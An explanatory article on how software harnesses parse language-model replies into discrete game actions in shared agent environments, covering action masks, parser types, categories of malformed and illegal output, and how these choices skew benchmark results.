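# Turning Language Model Text into Discrete Actions in Shared Agent Environments

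## Fixed action lists and text-producing models

Researchers often study artificial agents in simulated environments, many of them small games, where an agent observes a situation, acts and receives a reward. Most of these environments come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. Many accept an action only as a number from a fixed list, such as 3 for "left", but a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, produces text. Using a language model in such an environment therefore requires software that turns each reply into one of the listed numbers, with a rule for replies that match none of them. This rule affects the results, because a model that picks a good move but words it unexpectedly can get the same score as a model that picks a bad one.

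### The loop between agent and environment

Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the 2016 OpenAI Gym library, is the standard interface for environments with one agent. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main functions. `reset` puts the environment into a starting state and returns a first observation. `step` takes one action and is the only way to move the simulation forward. When the environment is in state s and the agent supplies an action a, the environment draws the next state s′ from a distribution T(s, a), and `step` returns an observation of s′ and a reward R(s, a, s′). According to the reference page for Gymnasium's *Env*, `step` also returns two flags for the end of the episode and a dictionary of diagnostic information. One of the flags, `truncated`, marks an episode that ran out of time, not a reply that ran out of tokens. The agent then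 picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until one of the flags is true.

Every environment also declares an action space, the set of valid inputs to `step`. The simplest kind is discrete. In Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide, a discrete space of size n consists of the integers 0 to n−1, so an environment with two actions accepts 0 and 1. These integers have no inherent meaning. A trained policy doesn't need a human-readable key that links 0 to "push left", but a language model can do little without one.

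Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) extend the same design to several agents in *PettingZoo* and argue for a turn-taking loop. The library names the agent whose turn it is, gives that agent its latest observation, executes its action through `step`, and moves on to the next agent. Game code nearly always resolves actions one after another, they say, so when an interface treats actions as simultaneous, the second agent acts on an observation that is already out of date. They found a bug of this sort, unnoticed for years, in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clear a dirty river so that apples grow. When two agents fired their cleaning beams on the same turn, swapping the agents' labels changed how many river tiles were cleaned.

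### Listed actions and legal actions

In a small invented game, two agents, M and T, take turns acting on a five-by-five grid and share one berry patch. A language model controls M and a trained policy controls T. The action list has six entries: 0 stay, 1 up, 2 down, 3 left, 4 right, 5 harvest. Harvesting removes one berry from the agent's own cell and earns the agent 1 point. It is legal only on a cell with berries. The other five actions are always legal, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is.

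Index 5 is always on the list, but the rules permit it only in some states. The declared action space cannot represent this restriction. In Gymnasium's source code, the membership test for a discrete space checks whether a value is an integer in the right range, regardless of the game's state. Many environments with state-dependent rules therefore supply an action mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per action. On a berry cell the mask is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], and everywhere else it is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0]. Masks are optional in PettingZoo's turn-taking interface, the *AEC API*. Some environments put them in the observation, some put them in the diagnostic dictionary, and some have none.

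A mask marks which actions an agent should choose from, but `step` need not enforce it. In the code for PettingZoo's *Tutorial* on masking, a prisoner and a guard move on a seven-by-seven grid with four actions, and the mask is meant to keep the guard off the escape cell. But `step` never reads the mask and would carry out a move onto that cell anyway. The mask also rules out some moves that would land well away from the escape cell, because its test compares columns and rows separately. A guard that samples under the mask can therefore have fewer moves to choose from than one that ignores it. This matters when one guard is a trained policy with the mask built in and the other is a language model whose prompt never mentions it.

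### Six scores against a whole vocabulary

A trained policy for the berry game is typically a neural network with six outputs, one score per action. The software exponentiates the scores, divides each result by the total to get probabilities, and either samples an action or picks the most likely one. The result is always an integer from 0 to 5, regardless of what the network has learned.

Ensuring that the chosen action is legal requires a mask. Suppose T stands on an empty cell, where harvesting is illegal, and its scores are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, with the 2 for harvest. Without a mask, T attempts to harvest with probability 0.47. To apply the mask, the software replaces the harvest score with a very large negative number before it computes the probabilities. The probability of harvest drops to zero, "up" and "right" rise to 0.32 each, and the other three actions get 0.12 each. OpenSpiel,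 a library of board and card games, supplies masks for this purpose, and SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO* builds the procedure into PPO, a widely used training algorithm. A trained policy therefore always outputs an index from the list, but the action is guaranteed to be legal only if the software applies an accurate mask.

A language model generates text one token at a time and has no separate output for an action such as "harvest". A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model emits a stop token or reaches a length limit. Vocabularies commonly contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The game has six actions, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens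 has 10^50 possible ten-token replies.

A clear prompt makes a usable reply likely, and with a strong model and a simple format it may be almost certain, but ordinary sampling doesn't guarantee it. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero doesn't guarantee it either. The software then always picks the most likely token, which makes the reply more repeatable, but the repeated reply can still be badly formatted.

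### The harness and its map

The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It writes the prompt, reads the reply, handles errors and submits the action. MOSAIC, an open-source platform from a group based mainly at the Beijing Institute of Technology, has a typical harness. According to the documentation for MOSAIC's language-model component, the harness turns a small array of numbers into sentences describing, for example, a red ball one step ahead and a green goal two steps east. It sends these to the model and parses the reply into a discrete action. The platform's soccer game has eight actions, numbered from 0 (stand still) to 7 ("done").

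The parser is the part of the harness that reads the reply. Mousa, Khajiev and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, write it as a function φ from Σ*, the set of all possible strings, to the action list A = {1, ..., K}. Taken literally, that function assigns an action to every string, including an empty reply and a sonnet. Practice is messier, and the platform's documentation itself lists agent strategies that retry and fall back when parsing fails. (The numbering needs care too. The formal list starts at 1 and the soccer list at 0, and a harness that mixed the two conventions would be off by one on every turn.) A definition with room for failure adds one value:

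f : Σ* → A ∪ {⊥}

The symbol ⊥, pronounced "bottom", stands for "no action". It is used only inside the harness, because the game advances only when `step` receives an action. When the harness gets ⊥, it must ask the model again, submit an action in the model's place, or stop the game. In a turn-taking game, the other agents wait until it does.

Only what comes out of this process reaches the environment. Write x(s) for the prompt that the harness builds in state s, and p(t | x(s)) for the probability that the model replies with text t. The probability that the parser returns action a is then

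P(a | s) = the sum of p(t | x(s)) over all replies t with f(t) = a,

and the probability of ⊥ is the same sum over all the replies in which the parser finds nothing. An experimenter who counts actions is estimating P, and P belongs to the model and the map together.

A made-up example shows how much the map can affect the results. M stands on a berry cell, and over 100 samples the model replies "Action: 5" 70 times, "I'll pick a berry" 20 times and "Action: 4" 10 times. A parser that accepts only a number after "Action:" gives 70% harvest, 10% right and 20% ⊥. A parser that also accepts "pick a berry" gives 90% harvest and 10% right. If the harness turns ⊥ into "stay", an experimenter using the first parser reports that the model passes up the berry on 30% of turns, while one using the second reports 10% from the same replies.

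### One reply, from text to state

M is on a cell with three berries, and T is two cells away. The harness writes a prompt with M's and T's positions, the three berries, the six numbered actions and an instruction to finish with "Action:" and a number. The model generates a reply token by token, saying that there are berries here and no reason to move, and ends it with "Action: 5".

The parser searches for "Action:" and finds the character "5" after it. Gymnasium's membership test rejects the character "5" and accepts the integer 5, so the harness has to convert the character to an integer. Skipping the conversion may not raise an error. For example, the `step` function in PettingZoo's masking tutorial compares the action with 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn. A string matches none of them, so the agent would stand still for the whole game.

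The harness then looks up entry 5 of the mask, finds a 1, and calls `step(5)`. The berry count on the cell falls from three to two, M receives 1 point, and the turn passes to T. The environment receives only the integer, not the model's reasoning about the berries, so the state would have changed in the same way if the model had written 5 for a bad reason or by accident.

Turn-taking also helps in this example, because nothing could change between the harness describing the cell and M acting. If moves were simultaneous and only one berry were left, T's harvest might resolve first, making M's 5 illegal even though the prompt was correct and the model had read it correctly.

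### Different kinds of agent in one game

The berry game is a shared environment, in which agents of different kinds act through the same interface. MOSAIC is a general platform for building such environments. Mousa and colleagues observe that Gymnasium and PettingZoo standardised the environment's side of the loop but not the agent's side. Trained policies take arrays of numbers and return integers, language models take and return text, and humans need a screen and a keyboard. MOSAIC therefore wraps each agent in an operator, and every operator has the same function, which takes an observation and returns an action. According to MOSAIC's documentation, the environment by design needs no information about what kind of agent the operator wraps.

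A short configuration file then assigns an agent to each slot. In the paper's soccer example, the green team is a trained policy and GPT-4o (at temperature zero), and the blue team is a second copy of the policy and a random player. A human can take a slot through the keyboard. The platform runs different line-ups from the same random seeds, side by side in lock-step for a person to watch or in long scripted batches. Language models play only in grid worlds and similar discrete games because Mousa and colleagues judge these models unsuited to continuous motor control. The paper describes the design and planned experiments, and leaves the results to a companion paper.

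Shared seeds give every line-up the same start, but the games diverge at the first different action. In a multi-agent game, that action changes the state for every agent, whether the model chose it or the harness submitted it on the model's behalf.

The agents also differ in what can go wrong between decision and action:

| Agent | What it emits | Can it miss the list? | Can it pick a listed but illegal action? |
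| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained policy | an index from n scores | no | yes, if no mask applies |
| Random player | a draw from the action space | no | yes, if no mask applies |
| Script | whatever its code returns | only through a bug | yes, if the code skips the check |
| Human | a key press | rarely; software can ignore an unassigned key | yes |
| Language model | a string of tokens | yes | yes |

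An invalid output is any reply that does not yield an action the environment will execute in the current state. Such outputs are therefore mostly a problem for the language model. Any player can break a rule if nothing prevents it, but only the language model routinely risks choosing a legal action that never reaches the environment.

In a shared environment, the other agents benefit from that. Suppose M and T are equally good at the berry game, the patch yields 40 berries over 100 turns each, and each agent's share is proportional to the number of turns on which it acts. If all of M's replies yield executable actions, each agent gets 20 berries. If M's validity rate, the share of turns on which its first reply yields an executable action, is instead 90%, and the harness submits "stay" on the other turns, T acts on 100 turns and M on 90. T then gets about 21.1 berries and M about 18.9. T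 gains about one berry without changing its behavior, and a reader of the score table would conclude that the trained policy is somewhat better at foraging.

The experiments that Mousa and colleagues plan are exposed to this problem. One of them pairs a language model with a trained policy and, to test whether the model contributes at all, compares that team with one whose second player does nothing on every turn. If the harness substitutes "still" for every reply it cannot parse, a model whose replies never parse will act exactly like the idle player. The score would be correct, but readers could not tell from the score whether the model cannot play or the parser cannot read its replies.

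They do address a different confound by training their policies alone, so that no policy is adapted to a particular kind of partner. They argue that this leaves the kind of agent as the only experimental factor. That seems too strong to me as a general claim about such comparisons, because only the language model acts through a parser, so the kind of agent and the presence of a parser always vary together.

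The game record may not help to distinguish them either. The per-step message that Mousa and colleagues describe contains the action, the reward, an end-of-episode flag and display data. Those fields alone are not enough to calculate the validity rate, because a "still" the model chose looks identical to one the harness supplied.

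## The ways an output can fail to be an action

A log of submitted actions doesn't show whether M chose a "stay" or the harness supplied it, so the harness has to save each reply and record anything wrong with it.

An output is malformed if the parser cannot read exactly one listed action from it. If the parser can, but the rules forbid that action in the current state, the output is an illegal action. Any other output is valid, even if the move is a bad one. The cause of each malformed output is worth recording because different causes need different fixes. For example, a higher token limit helps when a reply was cut off, but not when it names two moves.

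In the examples below, the prompt tells M to finish with "Action:" and a number, and the parser accepts nothing else.

| What happened | Class | M's position | M's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken format | malformed | on a berry cell | "I'll pick a berry." |
| Two actions in one turn (ambiguous) | malformed | one cell left of the berries | "Action: 4, Action: 5" |
| Action outside the list | malformed | on a berry cell | "Action: 7" |
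| Truncated output | malformed | on a berry cell | "There are three berries here and T is two cells away, so if I" |
| Refusal | malformed | on a berry cell | "I don't want to play a game about stripping a patch bare." |
| Illegal action | illegal | on an empty cell | "Action: 5" |
| Poor action | valid | on a berry cell, last turn of the game | "Action: 0" |

A refusal counts as malformed even if it is well written, because the parser returns ⊥ for it just as it does for a typing error. The truncated reply counts as truncated only because it hit the token limit before M named an action. If M had written "Action: 5" and then run into the limit, the parser could still have extracted the action. Staying put on the last turn is a poor action because it gives up a certain point and there is no later turn to save the berries for.

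### Two published schemes

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 language models, mostly from 2023 or earlier, in eight environments and recorded how each episode ended. "Invalid Format" means the model did not follow the format instruction. "Invalid Action" means it followed the format but chose an action outside the permitted set or gave the wrong parameters. "Completed" means the episode finished normally, whether or not the model succeeded. An episode could also run out of rounds or overflow the model's context window. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended each way, averaged across models, and leaves out the few context overflows.

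| Environment | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of rounds | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 75.0 |
| Database | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 30.1 |
| Digital card game | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 14.0 |
| Household tasks | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Web shopping | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 54.9 |
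| Web browsing | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 56.6 |

The models are the same in every environment, so the range from 0% to 53.3% in the format column must come from the environments and their harnesses. In the household environment, for example, the harness replaced any reply in an invalid format with the valid action whose wording was most similar, as measured by BLEU, a score for word overlap. A format error therefore couldn't end an episode there, and the 0% doesn't measure how well the models followed the format.

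It is less clear how 64.1% of household episodes could still end in an invalid action. The most likely explanation is that the substitution applied only to badly formatted replies and let through well-formatted replies that weren't valid actions. In one transcript that fits this explanation, GPT-4 is looking for a bar of soap and gives as its action a statement that the task has failed because there is no soap in the room. The environment returns a message that nothing happens, and GPT-4, having lost only a turn, goes on to find the soap on the countertop and finish the task.

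The card game was stricter. A model had five chances to produce a legal move in the right format, and it lost the game if all five failed. Because the rules on errors were much stricter in some environments than in others, readers cannot convert these episode rates into per-turn validity rates or use them to rank the environments.

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors partly by whether the harness can still extract an action from the reply. The benchmark pairs two models in the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, where one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Each reply should contain a reasoning section, which may be empty, followed by a single action in a fixed format. The harness silently repairs minor faults. For larger faults, such as an action placed before the reasoning or extra text after the action, it executes the action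 if it can extract it and sends a "soft warning". If it can't, the error is "unsalvageable", and the harness submits "do nothing" and notifies the model of the error on its next turn.

Unsalvageable failures are either structural or semantic. In a structural failure, the reply contains no action, contains several actions, can't be parsed, or is truncated in a way that prevents the harness from recovering an action. In a semantic failure, the reply is well formed but the game can't execute the action. For example, the game marks each clickable part of the bomb with a letter, and the model may give a letter that isn't on the current screen or coordinates outside it.

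Doing nothing is also a move in this game. One puzzle requires a player to hold a button until the timer shows a particular digit, and until then waiting is the only valid action. A model that produces gibberish during the hold therefore makes the right move by luck.

Both schemes separate text the harness can't parse from actions the game can't carry out. Both would probably put "Action: 7" in the same class as "Action: 5" on an empty cell. The definitions above separate them because 7 is wrong on every cell, while 5 is wrong only on some, so only the 5 raises the question of whether M has its position right. The distinction is less clear when the list of actions changes from turn to turn. A letter missing from the current screen may have been on the previous one, so choosing it may be the same kind of mistake as harvesting an empty cell.

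Neither scheme has a class for refusals by the model. Parekh and colleagues do classify blocks by a provider's content filter, which sometimes occur because the models' messages often contain the word "bomb". The harness then gets an error code instead of a reply, and they count this as an infrastructure failure because the model never had a chance to answer. A written refusal from the model would presumably count as a structural failure, because it would contain no action.

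### Hard cases

**"Action: 6" from a model that counts from one.** The actions are numbered 0 to 5, so a reply of 6 is malformed by the definitions. Harvest is the sixth action on the list, so M probably means harvest. The larger problem is that the same habit changes M's other actions. If M counts from one, it writes 1 for "stay" and moves up, 4 for "left" and moves right, and 5 for "right" and tries to harvest, which is illegal on most cells. Only the harvest replies are outside the list and get recorded as malformed. The rest look like poor or illegal moves, and someone reading only the log of actions would think the player was confused. A single 6 isn't enough to show that M counts from one, but a long run of replies with several 6s and no 0s is nearly conclusive.

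A reply can be both malformed and illegal. If a model replies "Harvest" on an empty cell, a parser that accepts only numbers rejects it as malformed, while one that also accepts action names classifies it as illegal. A harness that stops at the first fault it finds never records the other. The categories used by Liu and colleagues have the same limitation, since a reply must follow the format before it can count as an invalid action. Over half the episodes in the database tasks ended on a format error, so a low rate of invalid actions there is weak evidence that the models were choosing permitted ones. Logging format and legality as two separate yes-or-no fields avoids the problem, provided someone can tell which action the model meant.

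**"I would rather leave the last berries."** M's reply is malformed because it rules out only one of the six actions. Moving away would leave the berries alone just as well as staying, so a parser that returns "stay" is guessing. The reply sounds like a refusal, but a refusal would decline every action on offer. An experimenter interested in restraint would want to read this reply more than any other malformed reply here. If the harness submits "stay" as a fallback, the log will appear to show restraint, but it would look the same after a typing error.

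**A correct action that appears only in the reasoning.** M writes that harvesting is clearly best here and then stops without an action line. The decision looks sound, but the output is malformed. Accepting such replies is risky because reasoning often mentions actions in order to reject them. Liu and colleagues report an example from the database tasks. Asked to change a team's capacity to 45,000, GPT-4 correctly identified the table, the column, the new value and the condition, and proposed to execute the operation. But it left out the required "Action" label, and the only SQL it wrote was a generic template with placeholders such as "table_name". A parser that ignored the missing label and took the code would have submitted the template.

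### Which failures are evidence about decisions

A missing bracket is very weak evidence about whether a model chose well. M may have chosen the right action and formatted it incorrectly, and the experimenter can often tell from the rest of the reply. Similarly, "Action: 4, Action: 5" is exactly the right plan from the cell next to the berries, but M mistakenly sent two turns' moves at once.

An illegal action is different because M has made a readable choice that the current state doesn't allow. If T took the last berry a turn ago and M still tries to harvest, M may have failed to track what was left in the patch. Liu and colleagues attribute both invalid formats and invalid actions mostly to poor instruction following, which seems hasty for invalid actions. In their data, open models ended 10.4% of episodes on an invalid format and 13.6% on an invalid action, against 6.0% and 4.6% for commercial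 models. The gap is much wider for invalid actions, as we would expect if they also had other causes, but this evidence is only suggestive because each figure combines results from a mix of environments.

Before attributing an illegal harvest to an error by M, the experimenter has to check that the prompt stated both the rule and the current berry count, since M needs both to determine whether a harvest is legal. The experimenter also has to rule out a numbering mix-up, as in the "Action: 6" case.

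*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) measures how much a model's ability to produce readable output can differ from its ability to plan. The model has to write a program that makes a robot move around a grid and pick up objects to reach a given final state. The programming language is new to the model, and the prompt gives its grammar with meaningless strings in place of familiar keywords such as "loop". For each of 200 tasks, the software first checks whether the program parses and then whether it produces the right final state.

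| Model | Programs that parse | Programs that reach the goal | Share of parsed programs that reach the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 58.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B have almost the same overall success rate but fail in different ways. GPT-5.2 nearly always writes a program that parses, but over a third of those programs end in the wrong state. Qwen3-32B often writes programs that don't parse, but the ones that do almost always get the robot where it should be.

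The right-hand column can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B's 100% score is based on only two programs. Even with a larger sample, the programs that parse may be the ones for easier tasks, so a model whose output fails to parse on hard tasks could look like a good planner. The same could happen in the berry game if M tended to break the format in complicated positions.

Li and colleagues, however, set out to measure whether a model can work within an unfamiliar grammar, so a missing bracket in this test is relevant evidence. Which failures are relevant depends on the claim. Suppose M gives 100 replies, of which 10 are malformed, 5 are illegal, 5 are valid but poor and 80 are good.

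- If the claim is that M can play the game through this harness without help, every failure counts and M scores 80%.
- If the claim is that M chooses well, the malformed replies drop out and M scores 80 out of 90, or 89%.
- If the claim is that M follows the format, the quality of the moves doesn't matter and M scores 90%.

Dropping the illegal actions as well would give 80 out of 85, or 94%. That would be hard to defend as a measure of decision skill, since it ignores M's attempts to harvest berries that aren't there.

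How to interpret a truncated reply also depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. In a turn-based game with a tight token limit, a truncated reply mostly shows that the limit was too tight. In the bomb game's real-time mode, the clock keeps running while the models write, and Parekh and colleagues treat the time this takes as part of the task. A model that is still reasoning when its 1,000 tokens run out has therefore failed at something the benchmark claims to measure. A refusal is evidence about what a model will and won't do, which matters a great deal in a safety test but hardly at all in a test of foraging.

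### The same behaviour, different symptoms

All this assumes that someone notices the failure, which depends heavily on the harness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, which examined bug reports for four open-source projects. These were two command-line coding assistants (OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI) and two frameworks for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). From 3,037 reports with enough discussion to analyse, they identified 255 bugs that appear only when the harness mishandles a particular model response.

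The most common symptom was a silent error, in which the agent seems to run normally and produces a plausible but wrong result. There were 108 of these, along with 71 crashes, 34 raw error messages in place of a normal reply, 33 unproductive retry loops, and 9 hangs.

Malformed output in a game most resembles a message template conflict, a bug in which the reply doesn't match the pattern the parser expects. In LangChain, 18 of the 23 such bugs were crashes. In one of them, a user's small model answered with a polite offer of help instead of the expected action markers, and the parser raised an exception. In CrewAI, only 3 of 16 were crashes, and 8 were silent errors, in which the program produced a plausible but wrong output.

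Overlong context can also cause either a crash or a silent failure. In CrewAI, an agent that was asked for one database record fetched ten thousand, and the next request to the model exceeded the context limit and crashed. In Codex, the harness compressed a long context into a summary that left out the agent's earlier file edits. The agent then made a new plan as though it had just started, and no warning appeared.

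The comparison isn't controlled. The projects attract different users, who connect different models to them, and the figures count bug reports rather than how often each bug occurs. Silent errors are probably even more common than the figures suggest, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. The projects are also coding assistants and general frameworks, not games.

Still, the mechanism also applies to the berry game. When a model writes "I'll pick a berry", one harness silently submits "stay", while another may raise an exception and end the run, which at least leaves an obvious gap in the data.

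The maintainers of these projects haven't settled where the fault lies either. For template conflicts, Chen and colleagues found that developers had merged a fix to the harness in 18 of 49 cases and explicitly blamed the model in 5. When the model had ignored an instruction but written something the harness could read, developers fixed the harness in 11 of 67 cases and blamed the model in 22. In most of the remaining cases of both kinds, developers joined the discussion but didn't settle where the fix belonged.

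## Reading an action out of free text

Whether a reply counts as malformed depends partly on the parser. Suppose M answers, "Going left would trap me, so I go right." A person would read this as "right", which is action 4 in the berry game. A parser may return "right", "left" or ⊥, depending on its rules.

### Fixed lines, patterns and JSON

The strictest parsers look for one agreed phrase and take whatever follows it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) used this method to grade language models on question-answering tasks. They prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, then used software to extract that answer and compare it with the correct one. The "Action:" line in the berry game works the same way. M's sentence contains no such line, so the parser returns ⊥.

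Programmers usually write such a rule as a regular expression, or regex, a pattern that describes which strings to accept. The pattern `Action: ([0-5])` matches the word "Action", a colon, a space and a digit from 0 to 5, and it captures the digit. The match fails if M puts the label in bold, as chat models often do, because the formatting asterisks come between the colon and the space. The pattern also captures the 4 in "Action: 42" unless it requires the line to end after the digit.

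A regex can also pick out actions that take parameters. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni et al., 2024) connects language models to the strategy game StarCraft II, where a player of one faction has more than 100 text actions, many of which need a target or a screen position. The model writes each action in the form `<ActionName(args)>`. The software searches the reply for segments of this form, looks up the matching game functions and executes them in order. Angle brackets are rare in ordinary prose, so the model's reasoning rarely matches by accident. M's sentence has none, so the result is again ⊥. But if M wrote "Going `<Left()>` would trap me, so I go `<Right()>`", software that executes every match in order would send M left first.

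JSON is a standard format for structured data that uses named fields, as in `{"action": 4}`. To extract an action, the parser finds the JSON object in the reply, decodes it and reads the field. It returns ⊥ for M's sentence, which contains no object. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let models reason in free text and then made them put the answer in a "final_answer" field, using constrained decoding to guarantee valid JSON.

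A reply can be valid JSON and still give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. In one maths example, the reasoning ended with $52,500 and the field contained 52. In another, the reasoning ended with 0 and the field contained 30. The correct answers were 25,000 and 10, so the model would have failed both problems anyway. In a game, however, such a mismatch changes which move the agent makes, even though the parser reads the field correctly.

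### Searching for an action's name

A more lenient parser searches the whole reply for any action name. M's sentence contains both "left" and "right", so the parser needs a rule for choosing between them. A first-match rule returns "left", the move M rejected, and a last-match rule returns "right". A parser that requires exactly one name returns ⊥.

Last match suits replies that give the reasoning before the choice, an order many prompts specify. For example, *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventure games and asked for brief reasoning followed by a single command on every turn. But if M writes "I go right, because going left would trap me", last match returns "left" and first match returns "right".

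Action names can also appear in the text with other meanings. A parser that takes the last match returns "left" for "I'll harvest, since there are three berries left". A parser that searches for digits also returns "left" for "There are 3 berries here", because 3 is the index for that action.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, used name matching in a baseline system that showed a model a screenshot of a video game and asked for one action at a time. The parser worked in three steps:

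1. It looked for a known action name anywhere in the reply, ignoring capital letters.
2. If it found none, it consulted a table of synonyms, which turned "jump" into "up", for example.
3. If that also failed, it chose the first action on the list as a fallback.

They don't specify the order in which the software tried the action names, and the result for M's sentence depends on that order. A parser that goes down the berry game's list tries "stay", "up", "down" and then "left", which matches. If the list ran clockwise from "up", the parser would match "right" first, and the same reply would produce the opposite move.

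This kind of matching also finds names inside longer words. "I suppose harvesting is best" contains "up", so a parser that checks action names in the berry game's order moves M up. Matching only whole words fixes that case, but not the one about the berries that are left, because "left" is a whole word there. Tong and colleagues reduced these risks by telling the model to reply with only the action name. The parser is then safe as long as the model follows the instruction, but replies that include an explanation anyway are the most likely to be misread.

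### Matching by meaning

A parser can also compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Using embeddings to match a model's text to permitted actions goes back to *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022). A model wrote each step of a household chore in its own words, and the software replaced that step with the most similar action that the simulator accepted.

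Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, applies the method to simulated research projects. The agent proposes a topic or a study in free text, and the software compares the proposal with descriptions of the available options. Write a for the agent's text, d_j for the description of option j, and E for the embedding model. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(E(a), E(d_j)) = E(a) · E(d_j) / (‖E(a)‖ ‖E(d_j)‖)

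The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. With two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The software selects the option j* with the highest similarity and accepts it if

cos(E(a), E(d_j*)) ≥ τ,

where τ (tau) is a threshold that the experimenter sets. Below the threshold, the action is invalid and the agent stays where it is. Without a threshold, the parser would find a "most similar" action for every reply, including a refusal.

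In an invented example, M's sentence has a similarity of 0.62 to "move right", 0.60 to "move left" and less than 0.40 to everything else. With τ = 0.5 the parser returns "right", and with τ = 0.7 it returns ⊥. "Right" is correct here, but the parser may also return it for "Going right would trap me, so I go left", which contains the same words and may have almost the same vector. Raising τ doesn't fix this, because both directions score about equally well. A better safeguard is to require a minimum gap between the best and second-best scores.

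Embeddings suit Cui's task better than the berry game, because an agent can word a research proposal in many ways and the options differ in subject matter. After each result, the agent can repeat the study, draw a conclusion or explore a new subtopic. The software detects the first two by direct string matching and uses embeddings only to identify which new subtopic the agent means.

Cui's software also rejects a proposal if the agent hasn't yet explored the topics it depends on. It responds as it does to low similarity, by giving the agent a stronger hint. A count of invalid actions would therefore combine malformed and illegal ones.

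### A second language model as parser

The most flexible option is to ask another language model which action the reply states. A capable model would almost certainly return "right" for M's sentence, whichever clause came first. The table shows how each type of parser handles both clause orders, using the berry game's list.

| Parser | "Going left would trap me, so I go right." | "I go right, because going left would trap me." |
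| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed "Action:" line | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Regex for bracketed actions | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| JSON field | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Name search, first match | left | right |
| Name search, last match | right | left |
| Name search, exactly one name | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Names tried in list order | left | left |
| Embedding with threshold | right, left or ⊥, depending on the model and τ | right, left or ⊥, depending on the model and τ |
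| Second language model | right, almost certainly | right, almost certainly |

A language model may also change the answer it is supposed to extract. Nguyen and colleagues found this in the logs of an earlier study by Tam and colleagues (2024), in which one model extracted the answers from another model's replies. One task was to join the last letters of several words. Models often put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and the extracting model could turn an incorrect answer into a correct one by removing them. Nguyen and colleagues give no figure for how often this happened.

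Removing a hyphen is fairly harmless, but a parser with access to the game state could replace M's choice with a better one. If M tries to harvest on an empty cell, the parser might detect that the move is illegal and return "right", towards the nearest berries, so the log would show a sensible move that M never chose. A harness can reduce this risk by giving the parser only the reply and the list of actions, and by letting it return "no action stated". The list should include every action, not only the legal ones, because otherwise the parser may replace an illegal choice with a legal one.

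When a second language model is used as the parser, its output may need parsing too. In a medical diagnosis task, Nguyen and colleagues found that the second model sometimes put a conversational introduction before the diagnosis, which made a correct answer harder to extract. Asking the model for only an index helps, but the index must still be extracted from generated text.

### False rejection and false acceptance

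Parsers can make two kinds of error. As before, f(t) is the parser's result on reply t. The action that a careful human reader finds in the same reply is g(t), with g(t) = ⊥ if the reply doesn't state exactly one action.

- **False rejection:** g(t) is an action, but f(t) = ⊥. The model stated a choice and the parser missed it.
- **False acceptance:** f(t) is an action, but f(t) ≠ g(t). The parser returned an action that the model didn't state.

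The fixed-line parser makes a false rejection on M's sentence, and the first-match parser makes a false acceptance. But if the test were whether M follows the format, rejecting the sentence would be correct.

Making a parser more lenient tends to replace false rejections with false acceptances. Each new rule applies only to replies that the stricter rules couldn't parse, which include truncated replies, refusals and replies that discuss several actions. Many of these replies name an action without choosing it.

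Suppose M gives 100 replies, of which 80 have a correct "Action:" line, 12 state a choice only in prose, and 8 state no single choice. A strict parser reads the 80 correctly and rejects the other 20, so it makes 12 false rejections and no false acceptances. The experimenter then adds a last-match search for replies without an "Action:" line. Suppose the search reads 9 of the 12 prose choices correctly and 3 incorrectly, and finds an action's name in 5 of the 8 replies that state no single choice.

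| | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct actions | 80 | 89 |
| False rejections | 12 | 0 |
| False acceptances | 0 | 8 |
| Correct rejections | 8 | 3 |
| Share of replies yielding an action | 80% | 97% |

The lenient parser recovers nine more of M's choices, which may well be worth having. But the 97% is misleading because only 92 of the 100 replies stated a choice. If all these actions are legal, 97% is also M's validity rate, so the eight errors make M look better at following instructions than it is.

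False acceptances are also harder to find than false rejections. A false rejection leaves a ⊥ in the log, so someone who sees 20 of them can read the replies to find out why. After a false acceptance, the harness submits a listed action, the game carries it out if it is legal, and the log shows no error, so M appears to have chosen the action. Both the step log that Tong and colleagues describe for their baseline and MOSAIC's step messages list the action taken but not the reply it came from.

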